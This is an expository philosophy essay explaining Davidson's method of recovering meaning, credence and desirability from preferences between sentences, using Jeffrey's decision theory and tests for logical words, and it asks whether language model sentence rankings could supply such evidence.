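# Davidson's preference-for-truth method applied to language model sentence rankings

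## What problem was Davidson solving?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher who wrote on language, action and the mind. Much of his work concerns what he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter must work out what a speaker means without knowing his language or, in any detail, what he believes or wants. In his 1980 essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", also in his collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson proposed that the interpreter could do this using only evidence about which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, gathered for many pairs. He thought that with enough of these comparisons she could recover what the sentences mean, how strongly the speaker believes each one, and how much he wants each one to be true.

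Davidson only sketched the procedure. Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, can now compare thousands of sentences, so they seem to offer a ready-made way to test it. Whether they do depends on the method's requirements, which follow from the problem Davidson was trying to solve.

### Meaning and belief

Suppose a speaker says "It's raining" on a dry afternoon. He may have mistaken a neighbour's sprinkler for rain, or he may use "raining" to mean what other people call "overcast", in which case he has made no mistake. His remark is consistent with both explanations because it depends on both what he means by the sentence and what he believes about the weather. Davidson called the attitude that such a remark expresses *holding a sentence true*, and described it as a "vector of two forces" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*).

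His own example, in the essay "What Thought Requires" from the same collection, is a learner who says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. Either she has misapplied the concept cow or she has correctly applied a different concept that includes bulls. Her use of that one sentence can't settle which. If the interpreter has a fair idea what "That's an udder" means for her, he can see whether she accepts it in front of cows and rejects it in front of bulls, and start to work out what she counts as a sign of what. But he has to begin without knowing her meanings or her beliefs, and he needs each to work out the other.

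W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson at Harvard, had offered one approach. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist can try the word out on him in various circumstances and note when he assents or dissents. If he assents when there is a rabbit about and dissents when there isn't, she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a tentative translation. Quine called this radical translation. It assumes that the man believes there is a rabbit in front of him when she would believe it. By holding belief roughly constant, she can attribute the rest of the pattern of assent to meaning. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, a name that comes from Neil Wilson. It requires the interpreter to read a speaker as largely consistent and largely right.

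Davidson took over Quine's approach but changed much of it. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, counts at least six differences. Quine's linguist pairs sentences with sentences, and so could produce a manual for translating into a language that its reader doesn't understand. Davidson wanted the interpreter to know what conditions in the world make a sentence true. Quine tied "Gavagai" to a pattern of stimulation at the nerve endings, while Davidson tied it to the rabbit that both people can see. Quine, a strict behaviourist, confined the data to outward assent and dissent, whereas Davidson let the interpreter start from the attitude of holding a sentence true, which assent makes visible. Quine was also willing to give up the assumption of agreement for a striking gain in simplicity. Davidson thought the assumption was necessary. If someone's supposed beliefs came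 out mostly false and inconsistent, he would conclude that the interpreter had got the beliefs wrong or that there was nothing to interpret.

Davidson later divided charity into two demands, coherence and correspondence, which Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson*. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's attitudes largely rational. This lets her identify logical words. For example, if a speaker who accepts two sentences joined by some particle always accepts each of them separately, whatever the sentences, the particle probably means "and". Correspondence requires her to take the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place. This lets her interpret a sentence he accepts when a rabbit appears as being about the rabbit.

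Speakers understand any number of sentences they have never heard, so an interpretation can't simply list sentences with their meanings. Davidson borrowed a form for it from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for an artificial language. A theory in Tarski's style has a finite set of axioms about words and ways of combining them, from which one can derive a statement of when each sentence of the language is true. For German, with English as the interpreter's language, one such statement is: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski assumed that the sentence on the right translated the one on the left, and used this to define truth. Davidson instead assumed that we already understand truth, and used the theory to explain meaning.

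The evidence for such a theory is which sentences speakers hold true, and when. The interpreter observes that people in the community hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, a rabbit is in view. She infers that "Gavagai", as spoken by one of them at a given time, is true if and only if a rabbit is then in view of the speaker. The principle of charity justifies this inference from a claim about their attitudes to a claim about their language.

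An obvious objection is that, since snow is white and grass is green, it is equally correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, and nobody would call that the meaning. Davidson answered that no theory delivers this result in isolation. Axioms that produced it would have to connect "Schnee" with grass, say, and the error would then spread to every other sentence containing "Schnee", including "Das ist Schnee", which Germans say while pointing at snow. This answer works well for speakers who can point at things, because it relies heavily on sentences used in the presence of what they are about.

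Even with charity, more than one theory will fit the evidence, because the interpreter can often assign a sentence a different meaning and compensate by assigning the speaker different beliefs. Davidson accepted this and didn't find it alarming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that he compared such theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures without contradicting each other.

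### Belief and desire

Action has the same structure. A man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Explaining the flip requires both the desire and the belief, but an onlooker sees only the flip. The problem is harder when we ask how strong the desire and the belief are. A woman who turns down a bet on a horse may think the horse is slow, or the prize may not interest her. Her refusal depends on how likely she thinks the horse is to win and how much she values the prize, and the onlooker knows neither.

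One way around this is to fix one of the quantities from outside, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by using gambles with stated odds. Moscati gives an example in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Suppose someone is equally happy with $600 for certain or a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 with probability 0.4. If $500 is worth 0 to her and $1,000 is worth 1, then $600 must be worth 0.6. But this calculation is right only if she believes the announced odds, and in the early 1950s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people who bet do not weigh probabilities as the calculation assumes.

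The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already dealt with the harder case in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", starting only from choices among gambles.

His first step is to find an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B, and an event E makes no difference to her in itself. The experimenter offers her a choice between "A if E happens, B if it doesn't" and "B if E happens, A if it doesn't". She will choose the first gamble if she thinks E is more likely than not, and the second if she thinks it is less likely. If she is indifferent between them, her degree of belief in E is one half. The experimenter learns this from her preferences, without asking what she believes.

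With E in hand, Ramsey could compare distances between values. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if E, D if not" and "B if E, C if not". Every outcome counts for half, so

value(A) + value(D) = value(B) + value(C),

and therefore value(A) − value(B) = value(C) − value(D). The improvement from B to A matters to her as much as the improvement from D to C. Repeat the trick and it yields a scale of equal steps, with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, as on a thermometer.

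Once the values are known, her other degrees of belief follow. Let A be worth 10 to her and C worth 0. She is indifferent between getting B, worth 3, for certain and a gamble that pays A if some further event P happens and C if it doesn't. Then her degree of belief in P is 3/10. In general,

prob(P) = (value(B) − value(C)) / (value(A) − value(C)),

provided that P has no bearing on how good A, B and C are.

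This works only if her preferences are consistent. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C, and Ramsey needed several more conditions of this sort. Davidson thought that meeting such conditions was part of what it is to have preferences and beliefs at all, which gives them the same standing as charity in the theory of meaning. Quine's linguist and Ramsey's experimenter each have to work out two unknowns from one observable result, and both do it by assuming that the person's attitudes form a reasonable pattern.

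### Testing the theory on students

Davidson had done experimental work in decision theory. After he moved to Stanford in 1951, his colleagues Patrick Suppes and J. C. C. McKinsey drew him into a project on choice under risk. He later told the philosopher Ernie Lepore that he had rediscovered Ramsey's result during the project. After McKinsey died in 1953, Davidson and Suppes, neither of whom had run an experiment, recruited the psychologist Sidney Siegel.

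In the spring of 1954, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes had nineteen male students choose between gambles for money. They knew of Edwards's finding and designed the experiment so that their measurements would not depend on the subjects taking odds at face value. Their technical report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, presents the work as a theory for explaining and predicting individual decisions under risk. They concluded that utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to a person, can be measured, and that the results supported the expected-utility theory behind the measurement. The sample was small, and the method worked badly in a follow-up early in 1955, when Davidson and Suppes tried it on seven music students with classical LPs as the prizes. The students' choices were so often circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) that, according to Moscati,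 it was hard even to rank the records, probably because they seemed too much alike.

In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) then gave a version of the theory meant to be closer to what an experimenter can do. It uses a finite set of options, and its axioms lead to separate measurements of probability and utility.

Part of what Davidson brought to the philosophy of language was an idea of what a theory should be. Lepore and Ludwig cite two lessons from his intellectual autobiography. The first is that a few formal conditions on a simple relation can generate a rich structure. The second is that this structure has no bearing on the world until someone decides which observations it applies to.

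An experimenter who offers a subject two options describes them, so in effect the subject chooses between two sentences, and the experimenter assumes he knows what they mean to the subject. In the 1980 essay, Davidson wrote that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. The experiments may not have led directly to the essay, though. When Lepore suggested that this difficulty had joined his two lines of work, Davidson answered that at first thinking about events had joined them.

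### What each method borrows

By 1980 Davidson had turned the point about descriptions into an argument. Ramsey's data are preferences between gambles, and to understand a gamble, a person has to grasp that getting the prize depends on how the coin falls. An interpreter can't know that she has grasped this without already being well on the way to understanding her language, which a radical interpreter can't take for granted. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), had built a decision theory without gambles, in which people prefer one proposition to another. But a proposition is what a sentence says. As Rabinowicz points out, to record that someone prefers its being sunny to its being wet is to have interpreted that person already.

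A theory of meaning in turn needs degrees of belief. A speaker either assents to a sentence or doesn't, which is enough evidence for interpreting "Gavagai", where the linguist can look for the rabbit, but not for interpreting sentences about things the linguist can't observe. What someone means by "The pipes are about to burst" depends on what he would count as a reason for thinking so, and reasons vary in strength. Davidson's example was a pair of sentences that an interpreter has provisionally taken to mean that there is a patter on the roof and that it is raining. If she is right, a rise in the speaker's confidence in the first should raise his confidence in the second. She can check this only if she knows how strongly he believes each one, which Ramsey's method was supposed to measure.

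Davidson also objected to basing a theory of interpretation on assent alone, because holding a sentence true has no direct connection with action. To tell whether a speaker's "yes" is sincere, an interpreter has to make assumptions about what the speaker is trying to do, and so about what the speaker wants.

The interpreter can't apply decision theory first and then work out meaning, or the reverse, because she needs a result from each to start on the other. Davidson concluded that she must work out meaning, belief and desire together, from evidence that doesn't presuppose detailed knowledge of any of them.

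### Preferring true

The evidence Davidson settled on was a speaker's preference that one sentence be true rather than another. This preference depends on all three unknowns: what the speaker takes the sentences to mean, what he values, and how likely he thinks various states of the world are if a given sentence is true.

A person's beliefs affect which sentences he would rather have true. Suppose two patients understand "A letter has come from the hospital" in the same way, and both value good news at 10 and bad news at −10. The first thinks the news is good with probability 0.8, so the sentence is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to him, and he would rather have it true than a sentence worth 0 to him. The second puts the probability at 0.3, so the sentence is worth −4 to him and he has the opposite preference.

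A speaker's *credence* in a sentence s, which Davidson writes prob(s), is the degree to which he believes it, between 0 and 1. Its *desirability*, des(s), is how good he expects things to be if it is true; in the example, this is 6 for one patient and −4 for the other. Ranking sentences by credence can give a completely different order from ranking them by desirability. Most commuters would put "The train is late" far above "I have won the lottery" in credence and far below it in desirability. The preferences that Davidson's interpreter collects give her a ranking by desirability, and she has to infer the ranking by credence from it.

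Davidson also claimed that preferring true has the technical merit that one can describe it extensionally. A relation is extensional if it holds between things however one describes them. Reports of what people say or think usually fail this test. Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it doesn't follow that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves. The report depends on the words after "that", because they specify what he said. Preferring true relates an agent to two sentences, considered as strings of sounds or marks. If Karl prefers "Die Sonne scheint" true rather than "Es regnet", and these are the fourth and ninth sentences in a linguist's notebook, then he prefers the fourth sentence true rather than the ninth. The linguist can record this without knowing what either sentence means. The theory therefore avoids circularity,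 because she can state the data without specifying the contents of the attitudes involved.

In "What Thought Requires", Davidson calls preferring one sentence true rather than another a psychological concept, and a pretty complicated one. Someone who wants to apply his theory still has to find a procedure for telling when an agent has such a preference. Davidson wrote that if the interpreter hits on the wrong procedure, the theory will yield nothing intelligible, and she can try another. But a wrong procedure could also produce an orderly ranking of sentences, because it might track the agent's credences, which obey strict laws of their own.

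The interpreter also has more than the ranking to go on. In the 1980 essay, she has information about which events in the world cause the agent to prefer one sentence true rather than another. Like Quine's linguist, she is present to observe those events.

### Why language models look like a test case

Davidson and Suppes had to hire students and wait for them to choose. With a language model, a researcher can collect as many choices between pairs of sentences as her budget allows. She can get an ordering from the probabilities that the model assigns to sentences as pieces of text, or by having it choose between described outcomes. Either way, the model orders sentences, as Davidson wanted. She also has good reason to treat the sentences as uninterpreted, since people disagree about whether a model means anything by its words, or believes or wants anything. Davidson's method seems well suited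 to this case because it doesn't assume meanings, beliefs or desires at the start, and is supposed to derive all three.

Davidson would have been surprised by this application of his method. In "What Thought Requires", he held that a thinker needs concepts of lasting objects, of cause and effect, and of being mistaken. It must also share a world with another creature, so that it can check its own reactions against the other's. He doubted that any animal besides humans met these conditions and was certain that no machine did. He was writing before machines could hold a conversation, and he might have become less certain after talking to one. His conditions are harder to dismiss, because an interpreter begins to understand a speaker's language through the world they share, for example when both see a rabbit.

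It is therefore an open question whether any of the orderings that researchers obtain from language models shows which of two sentences the model would rather have true, as Davidson's interpreter needs. If one does, it is also an open question whether that ordering can determine meaning, credence and desirability together for a model, as Davidson hoped it would for a person.

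## How does a ranking of sentences yield beliefs and desires?

Davidson expected someone interpreting a person to start with a record of which sentences the speaker would rather have true, and to look in it for his words for "not", "and" and "or". She can then calculate how strongly he believes each sentence and how much he wants it to be true. After that, she works out what the sentences mean. Davidson said this order was logical rather than practical. He didn't think anyone learns a language or gets to know a neighbour this way, and wanted only to show that the evidence could be enough.

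### Why Jeffrey and not Ramsey

Ramsey's method uses gambles, and an interpreter can't tell whether a speaker has understood a gamble until she knows his language. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, also worried that the method needs an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself and whose probability, in the agent's eyes, doesn't depend on the prize. A man who badly wants to win a horse if a coin lands heads may start to feel that heads is likely. Experimenters can pick coins and cards for which these assumptions are plausible, but an interpreter has to work with whatever sentences the speaker has.

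Jeffrey's theory has no separate category of gambles. *Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Jeffrey makes propositions the objects of both belief and desire, and treats an act as a proposition the agent can make true. "I take an umbrella" therefore has a credence and a desirability, just as "It will rain tomorrow" does. The entry calls this arguably a weakness, since the agent must have degrees of belief about what he will do, as if he were considering someone else's options.

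Jeffrey's theory assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, and Davidson valued this uniformity. Jeffrey's calculations depend only on how propositions combine through "not", "and" and "or", so Davidson could replace propositions with uninterpreted sentences, as long as the interpreter could recognise the speaker's words for these connectives.

### The desirability axiom

Suppose an agent is certain that s and t are not both true, and thinks it possible that one of them is. Let w be the share of their combined credence that belongs to s:

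w = prob(s) / [prob(s) + prob(t)].

Then

des(s or t) = w × des(s) + (1 − w) × des(t).

This is the desirability axiom. Suppose a graduate is waiting for a letter that will offer her at most one post. A post in Rome would be worth 10 to her and a post in Leeds 2, and she gives each a credence of 0.1. Rome has half of the combined credence, so w is 0.5 and the desirability of "The letter offers Rome or Leeds" is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A post in Hull would also be worth 2, but she gives it a credence of 0.3. Here w is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the desirability of "The letter offers Rome or Hull" is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The second sentence is less desirable because she thinks Hull is more likely than Leeds, which gives Rome less weight in the average.

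Ethan Bolker, the mathematician whose axioms Jeffrey used, explains why the average takes this form. In *The Logic of Decision* (1998), notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour that share their title with Jeffrey's book, Bolker multiplies desirability by credence and calls the result value. The values of incompatible propositions add up, and so do their credences. The desirability of their disjunction is the total value divided by the total credence, much as density is mass divided by volume. When two liquids are mixed, the density of the mixture lies between their densities, nearer to that of the liquid with the larger volume.

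The two sentences have to be incompatible. A host might value dinner with only his brother at 5, dinner with only his sister at 5, and dinner with both at −10, because they will quarrel. He gives each of these three cases a credence of 0.2. "My brother comes" is then worth −2.5, since it is as likely as not to mean a quarrel, and "My sister comes" is worth the same. But "My brother or my sister comes" is worth 0, more than either, because a quarrel happens in only one of the three equally likely cases where it is true.

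Davidson could rely on incompatible pairs because logic supplies them for any sentence. "The agent bets one dollar" is true either together with "The next card is a club" or without it, and never both. Writing s for the first sentence and t for the second, Davidson gets

des(s) = [prob(s and t) × des(s and t) + prob(s and not-t) × des(s and not-t)] / prob(s).

Suppose the agent assigns a value of 4 to betting and seeing a club, −1 to betting and seeing another card, and 0 to not betting. His credence is 0.1 in the first combination and 0.3 in the second, so his credence that he will bet is 0.4. The value of betting is therefore (0.1 × 4 − 0.3 × 1) / 0.4 = 0.25. The sentence "I bet" works like one of Ramsey's gambles, but the interpreter has made fewer assumptions. The agent may like clubs for their own sake, or think he could win without a club or fail to win with one, and the values he assigns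 to the two combinations already reflect this.

### Getting a credence out of desirabilities

Now let t be not-s. The agent is certain that s and not-s are not both true and that one of them is, so their credences add up to 1, w is simply prob(s), and the axiom becomes

des(s or not-s) = prob(s) × des(s) + (1 − prob(s)) × des(not-s).

"s or not-s" is a tautology, a sentence true in virtue of its logical words alone. Writing T for it and solving for the credence gives

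prob(s) = [des(T) − des(not-s)] / [des(s) − des(not-s)],

as long as s and not-s differ in desirability. The bet is a quick check. The agent's credence that he will bet is 0.4, betting is worth 0.25 and not betting is worth 0, so des(T) = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The formula gives (0.1 − 0) / (0.25 − 0) = 0.4, which is the credence he started with.

Davidson follows Jeffrey in giving every tautology a desirability of 0. His reason is that nobody is pleased or sorry to learn that tomorrow it will snow or it won't. In the betting example, this only means subtracting 0.1 from every figure, and the credences stay the same. If des(s) = 3, des(not-s) = −1 and des(T) = 0, then

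prob(s) = (0 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 1/4 = 0.25.

The same credences follow if we picture a seesaw with the tautology as the pivot, s three units away on one side, and not-s one unit away on the other. It balances only if not-s weighs three times as much as s, so the credence of not-s is 0.75 and that of s is 0.25.

This notion of desirability is unlike the everyday one in a way that affects where sentences fall in the ranking. With des(T) at 0, the formula rearranges to

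des(s) = (1 − prob(s)) × [des(s) − des(not-s)].

The bracket is the difference it makes to the agent whether s is true or false. The factor in front shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in s, so a sentence he is nearly sure of has a desirability close to 0 however much he cares about it. Davidson's example is "I am not struck by a meteor before I finish this paragraph". Suppose the difference between being struck and not being struck is a million units, and the chance of a strike is one in a billion. Then the truth of the sentence is worth a thousandth of a unit, hardly more than a tautology, while "I am struck by a meteor" is worth almost minus a million. Davidson thought people mistake their horror of being struck for a high valuation of not being struck. He described a sentence's desirability as the price someone would pay to be certain that it is true, which is close to nothing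 if they are already nearly certain.

### Two limits on a coherent ranking

The desirability axiom restricts how a coherent agent can rank his sentences. If s and t are incompatible, the desirability of "s or t" is a weighted average of the desirabilities of s and t, so "s or t" never ranks above both or below both. This is the averaging condition. If the agent also ranks s above t and gives each nonzero credence, "s or t" ranks strictly between them.

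The condition is reasonable independently of the algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as the requirement that no proposition be strictly better or worse than all the ways in which it could come true. The graduate can't prefer "The letter offers Rome or Leeds" to both the offer of Rome and the offer of Leeds, because she would get one of them.

The averaging condition, applied to s and not-s, puts a tautology between them in the ranking. Davidson, again following Jeffrey, calls a sentence good if the agent prefers it to a tautology and bad if the agent prefers the tautology. So a sentence and its negation can't both be good or both be bad. If someone would be pleased to hear that a test result was clear, and also pleased to hear that it wasn't, he would have had reason to be pleased before he heard anything.

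The ranking excludes contradictions because an agent gives "s and not-s" a credence of 0, and the desirability axiom would then require dividing by 0. Davidson simply assumes that one can't choose to make a logically false sentence true.

### Finding the words for "not", "and" and "or"

So far we have assumed that the interpreter knows which words mean "not" and "or", but she can't assume this about a language she doesn't know. Davidson solved this by using the tautology rule as a test for a logical word. He looked for "not both" (the Sheffer stroke, written "|") because all the other truth-functional connectives can be built from it.

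Suppose the speaker has a word, "tol", that joins two sentences into a third. If "tol" means "not both", then "s tol s" means that s and s are not both true, which is a roundabout way of saying not-s. The word also yields a tautology. For any sentence a, "a tol a" is not-a, so "a tol (a tol a)" means that a and not-a are not both true. That holds whatever a is. Davidson uses a compound, "t tol u", in the place of a, and his sample tautology is

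Z = (t tol u) tol ((t tol u) tol (t tol u)).

The interpreter can now state the tautology rule without using a single word whose meaning she knows. For all sentences s, t and u:

- if the speaker ranks s above Z, he does not rank "s tol s" above Z;
- if he ranks Z above s, he does not rank Z above "s tol s".

Davidson also requires that "s tol s" and "t tol t" differ in desirability for some s and t. He claims that if "tol" is a truth-functional connective and meets all these conditions, it must be the Sheffer stroke.

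If "tol" meant "and", "s tol s" would be equivalent to s, and Z to "t and u". The first clause would then require that if the speaker ranks s above "t and u", he does not rank s above "t and u". No speaker who prefers any sentence to any conjunction can satisfy this, so the test rules out "and". It rules out "or" for the same reason. "If … then" satisfies both clauses trivially, because "if s then s" and Z are both tautologies. But then every "s tol s" would rank the same, which Davidson's extra requirement rules out. In "Expressing Evaluations", another essay in *Problems of Rationality*, he had used a different safeguard, which requires the speaker to be indifferent between "s tol t" and "t tol s". "If … then" fails this requirement because he would not be indifferent between "If the dam breaks, we leave" and "If we leave, the dam breaks". Rabinowicz denies that the published test singles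 out the Sheffer stroke even with the extra requirement.

Davidson also used a different test when he first published the essay in 1980, as "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action". According to Rabinowicz, the interpreter in that version looked for "neither … nor" by another method. Rabinowicz traces the Sheffer test to lectures that Davidson gave in Uppsala in the spring of 1980, and the extra requirement to a paper of 1990. But Rabinowicz and Österberg, reporting on the same lectures in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala* (1980), said that Davidson had not yet found a way to identify the connectives. The two accounts conflict, and the earlier one was written in the same year as the lectures. Either way, the text in *Problems of Rationality*, which contains both the Sheffer test and the extra requirement, is a revision. In a footnote, Davidson thanks the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger for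 showing him why an earlier attempt would not work.

Once the interpreter has "not both", the rest of the logical vocabulary follows, because a coherent agent ranks logically equivalent sentences equally. Suppose the speaker also has a word "nem" that he puts in front of sentences. If "nem s" ranks level with "s tol s" for every s, "nem" means "not". She can look for the other words in the same way:

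| Meaning | Ranks level, for all s and t, with |
|---|---|
| not s | s tol s |
| s and t | (s tol t) tol (s tol t) |
| s or t | (s tol s) tol (t tol t) |
| if s then t | s tol (t tol t) |

The match has to hold throughout the language. A single tie is no evidence, since an agent may happen to value two unrelated sentences equally.

### Comparing credences by order alone

To use the formula for prob(s), the interpreter needs numbers, but so far she has observed only which sentences the speaker prefers to others. Davidson derives credences from this ordering by looking at ties.

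Suppose someone ranks "Tomorrow passes without a nuclear war" equal to "Tomorrow I find a quarter in the street", though he would find a nuclear war enormously worse than not finding a quarter. Since the two sentences rank equally, the difference between their negations must come from his credences. He is almost certain that there will be no war and almost certain that he won't find a quarter. If, to use invented numbers, both sentences have value 1, a nuclear war has value −9,999 and not finding a quarter has value −0.01, the formula gives him a credence of 0.9999 that there will be no war and about 0.01 that he will find a quarter.

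The interpreter can compare credences without the numbers. If two sentences tie above the tautology and their negations also tie, she can conclude that he gives the two sentences the same credence. If their negations don't tie, he gives higher credence to the sentence with the worse negation. On the seesaw, a not-s further from the pivot needs less weight to balance an s at the same position, which leaves more weight for s. If two sentences tie below the tautology, he gives higher credence to the one with the better negation.

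The interpreter learns nothing from this about the probability of sentences that rank level with the tautology. If the speaker is unsure whether s is true and doesn't care, not-s ranks level with the tautology too, whatever his credence in s. For these sentences, and to check her results for the others, she can use another comparison from Jeffrey's theory, which works for incompatible sentences that are ranked equally. The graduate finds Leeds and Hull equally good. To find out which offer the graduate thinks more likely, the interpreter looks at how she ranks "Rome or Leeds" against "Rome or Hull". The graduate prefers the first, so she must think Hull likelier, since the likelier offer pulls the value of the disjunction further below that of Rome. If she were indifferent between the disjunctions, she would have to think Leeds and Hull equally likely.

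The answer ought not to depend on using Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a separate condition, called Impartiality: if adding one better or worse alternative to two tied sentences leaves them tied, adding any other must do so too. Few people would think of this condition unprompted, and Jeffrey admitted that "The axiom is there because we need it". Bolker calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". So Jeffrey hasn't avoided gambles entirely, since "Rome or Hull" is in effect a lottery ticket whose odds are set by the graduate's own credences. This still helps Davidson, because the interpreter can recognise the ticket as soon as she knows the word for "or".

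The interpreter can use comparisons to work out fractions. Suppose the Hull post could start in spring or in autumn, the graduate doesn't mind which, and the comparison with Rome shows that the graduate thinks them equally likely. Each then has half the credence of "The letter offers Hull". If the interpreter can halve these again, she has quarters, and she can compare other sentences of the same rank with them. She would find that Leeds, with a credence of 0.1 against Hull's 0.3, is more than a quarter but less than half as likely as Hull. She can narrow this range as far as she likes by halving further.

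Davidson says that the comparison through negations, "along with appropriate existence axioms", is enough to set up a scale of probability, and that the desirabilities are then easy to determine. He leaves the details to Jeffrey, who has a chapter in *The Logic of Decision* on how to get from preference to probability. The existence axioms are assumptions that the sentences needed for the comparisons, such as the two halves of Hull, are always available. Jeffrey could assume this because he was dealing with propositions, and any proposition divides further according to how some extra coin would land. A speaker's language may not contain enough sentences. Even if it does, the preferences fit many different assignments of credences and desirabilities. Davidson accepted this, since he expected the interpretation of words to be indeterminate in the same way.

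### From credences to meanings

At this point the interpreter has a credence and a desirability for every sentence, but she still doesn't know what any of them is about. She can tell only that certain sentences are true by their logic.

Davidson thought that the interpreter could next find the words for "every" and "some" from patterns in the sentences that the speaker holds true or false, though he says little about how. One clue is that a coherent person never gives a sentence more credence than something that follows from it. If sentences beginning with "gar" never have a higher credence than any of a whole family of sentences that differ from them, and from each other, in only one place, then "gar" may well mean "every". Finding these words also shows the interpreter which parts of a sentence are names and which are predicates, the parts that describe what the names stand for. The word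 for identity should be easy to spot. Someone who accepts "Cicero is Tully" and "Cicero was an orator" will also accept "Tully was an orator", and the same goes for almost any predicate. Davidson set aside exceptions like "is someone Tom believes to be an orator", where the pattern can fail because Tom may not know that Cicero and Tully are the same man.

The steps so far use only the speaker's preferences. Davidson says that to go further, the interpreter needs "some elaboration of the empirical basis of the theory", which means she has to observe which events around the speaker change his preferences.

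Suppose it makes a difference of 4 units to a man whether the sentence "The coffee is ready" is true. While the pot is still cold, he gives the sentence a credence of 0.05, so the formulas give it a desirability of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 and its negation −0.2. When he sees that the coffee is ready, his credence rises to 0.95, and the desirabilities drop to 0.2 and −3.8. He wants coffee as much as before, but the sentence now ranks only slightly above a tautology because he takes it to be true. The interpreter can calculate the change in credence from the change in desirabilities. If his credence regularly rises when the coffee is ready and not otherwise, she can hypothesize that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. Like Quine's linguist with the rabbit, she is relying on charity.

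The speaker's credences give the interpreter better evidence than plain assent would. If a sentence means "It is raining", glimpsing rain through a dirty window should raise his credence in it less than standing in a downpour. This pattern would support her reading of the sentence. Words like "that", "my" and "now" are especially useful at this stage because they tie a sentence to a particular thing, person or moment. If he says "That's a horse", she can look at what he is pointing to. The theory of truth has to account for such words, since the same sentence can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

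The interpreter can't point to most of what people talk about. To interpret predicates further from observation, Davidson relies on conditional probabilities, which show what the speaker counts as evidence for what. The conditional probability of s given t is prob(s and t) divided by prob(t), and she can calculate it because she already knows the speaker's word for "and". Suppose a chemist gives a credence of 0.3 to a sentence she doesn't understand, and 0.35 to one she has provisionally taken to mean that a strip of paper in the liquid turns red. His credence in both together is 0.28. His credence in the unknown sentence given the red paper is therefore 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.8, up from 0.3. He treats red paper as strong evidence for the sentence, so she can start to consider whether it means that the liquid is an acid. This relation would fit many other readings, and she would need a large number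 of such relations to narrow the choice. They also help her make sense of mistakes. If the speaker calls a cow a horse in fog, and his reasons would be good reasons for thinking something is a horse, she can attribute the mistake to the fog and keep her translation.

Once she understands the sentences, she knows the contents of his beliefs and desires. For example, she can say in her own words that the man with the coffee pot believes to degree 0.95 that the coffee is ready.

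The interpreter comes to words like "good" and "ought" last. The sentences ranked so far are plain descriptions, such as "Poverty is eradicated", which the speaker may want to be true. Davidson deliberately put off sentences like "It would be good if poverty were eradicated", which a speaker accepts or rejects like any other statement. He found it hard to believe that wanting something to be true and judging that it would be good could be entirely unrelated. But he didn't treat them as the same, because judging that an act is good differs from judging that one ought to do it, and neither is the same as preferring that it happen. He offered no rule for deriving a person's moral judgements from their preferences, and thought the relation between the two was very complicated.

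## Can the method find the logical words, and does any language have enough sentences?

Every step of Davidson's calculation uses the speaker's words for "not" and "or", so the interpreter can't begin until she has found them. The test for "not both" was Davidson's third attempt at a way to find them. Rabinowicz reconstructs all three attempts, partly from what Davidson told him, and then asks whether the last one works.

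### Neither … nor

In 1978, at a Wittgenstein seminar in Kirchberg, Davidson proposed that the interpreter look first for "neither … nor", which, like "not both", is enough to define all the other truth-functional connectives. If "tol" means "neither … nor", then "s tol s" means not-s. His test was whether the speaker prefers s to t exactly when he prefers "t tol t" to "s tol s", because anyone who would rather have s true than t true would rather have t false than s false.

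This fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a scientist has applied for two grants, and winning either is worth 5 units more to her than losing it. Her credence that she will win is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. With the tautology at 0, "I win the first grant" is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and "I win the second grant" is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. Losing the first is worth −1 and losing the second −4. She prefers winning the first to winning the second because it would be better news, but she would also rather lose the first than the second because she expected to win the second.

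Davidson partly saw the problem. He thought the interpreter should apply the test only to sentences that are probabilistically independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the speaker's credence in the other. This requires a way to recognise independence from preferences alone, which he thought someone could probably devise. But the philosopher Isaac Levi later proved that the preferences don't settle which sentences are independent. Levi suggested that the interpreter might use the principle of charity instead. Rabinowicz doubts this, because charity compares the speaker's beliefs with the interpreter's, and at this stage the interpreter doesn't know how strongly the speaker believes any sentence.

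Independence would not have saved the test anyway. Two unrelated committees may award the scientist's grants, so that neither result tells her anything about the other, and her preferences will still be as described. The test needs s and t to be equally likely in the speaker's eyes. With the tautology at 0,

des(not-s) = −des(s) × prob(s) / (1 − prob(s)),

so if s and t have the same credence, their negations rank in the opposite order. But the interpreter finds out which sentences have the same credence by comparing their negations, and for that she needs the word for "not".

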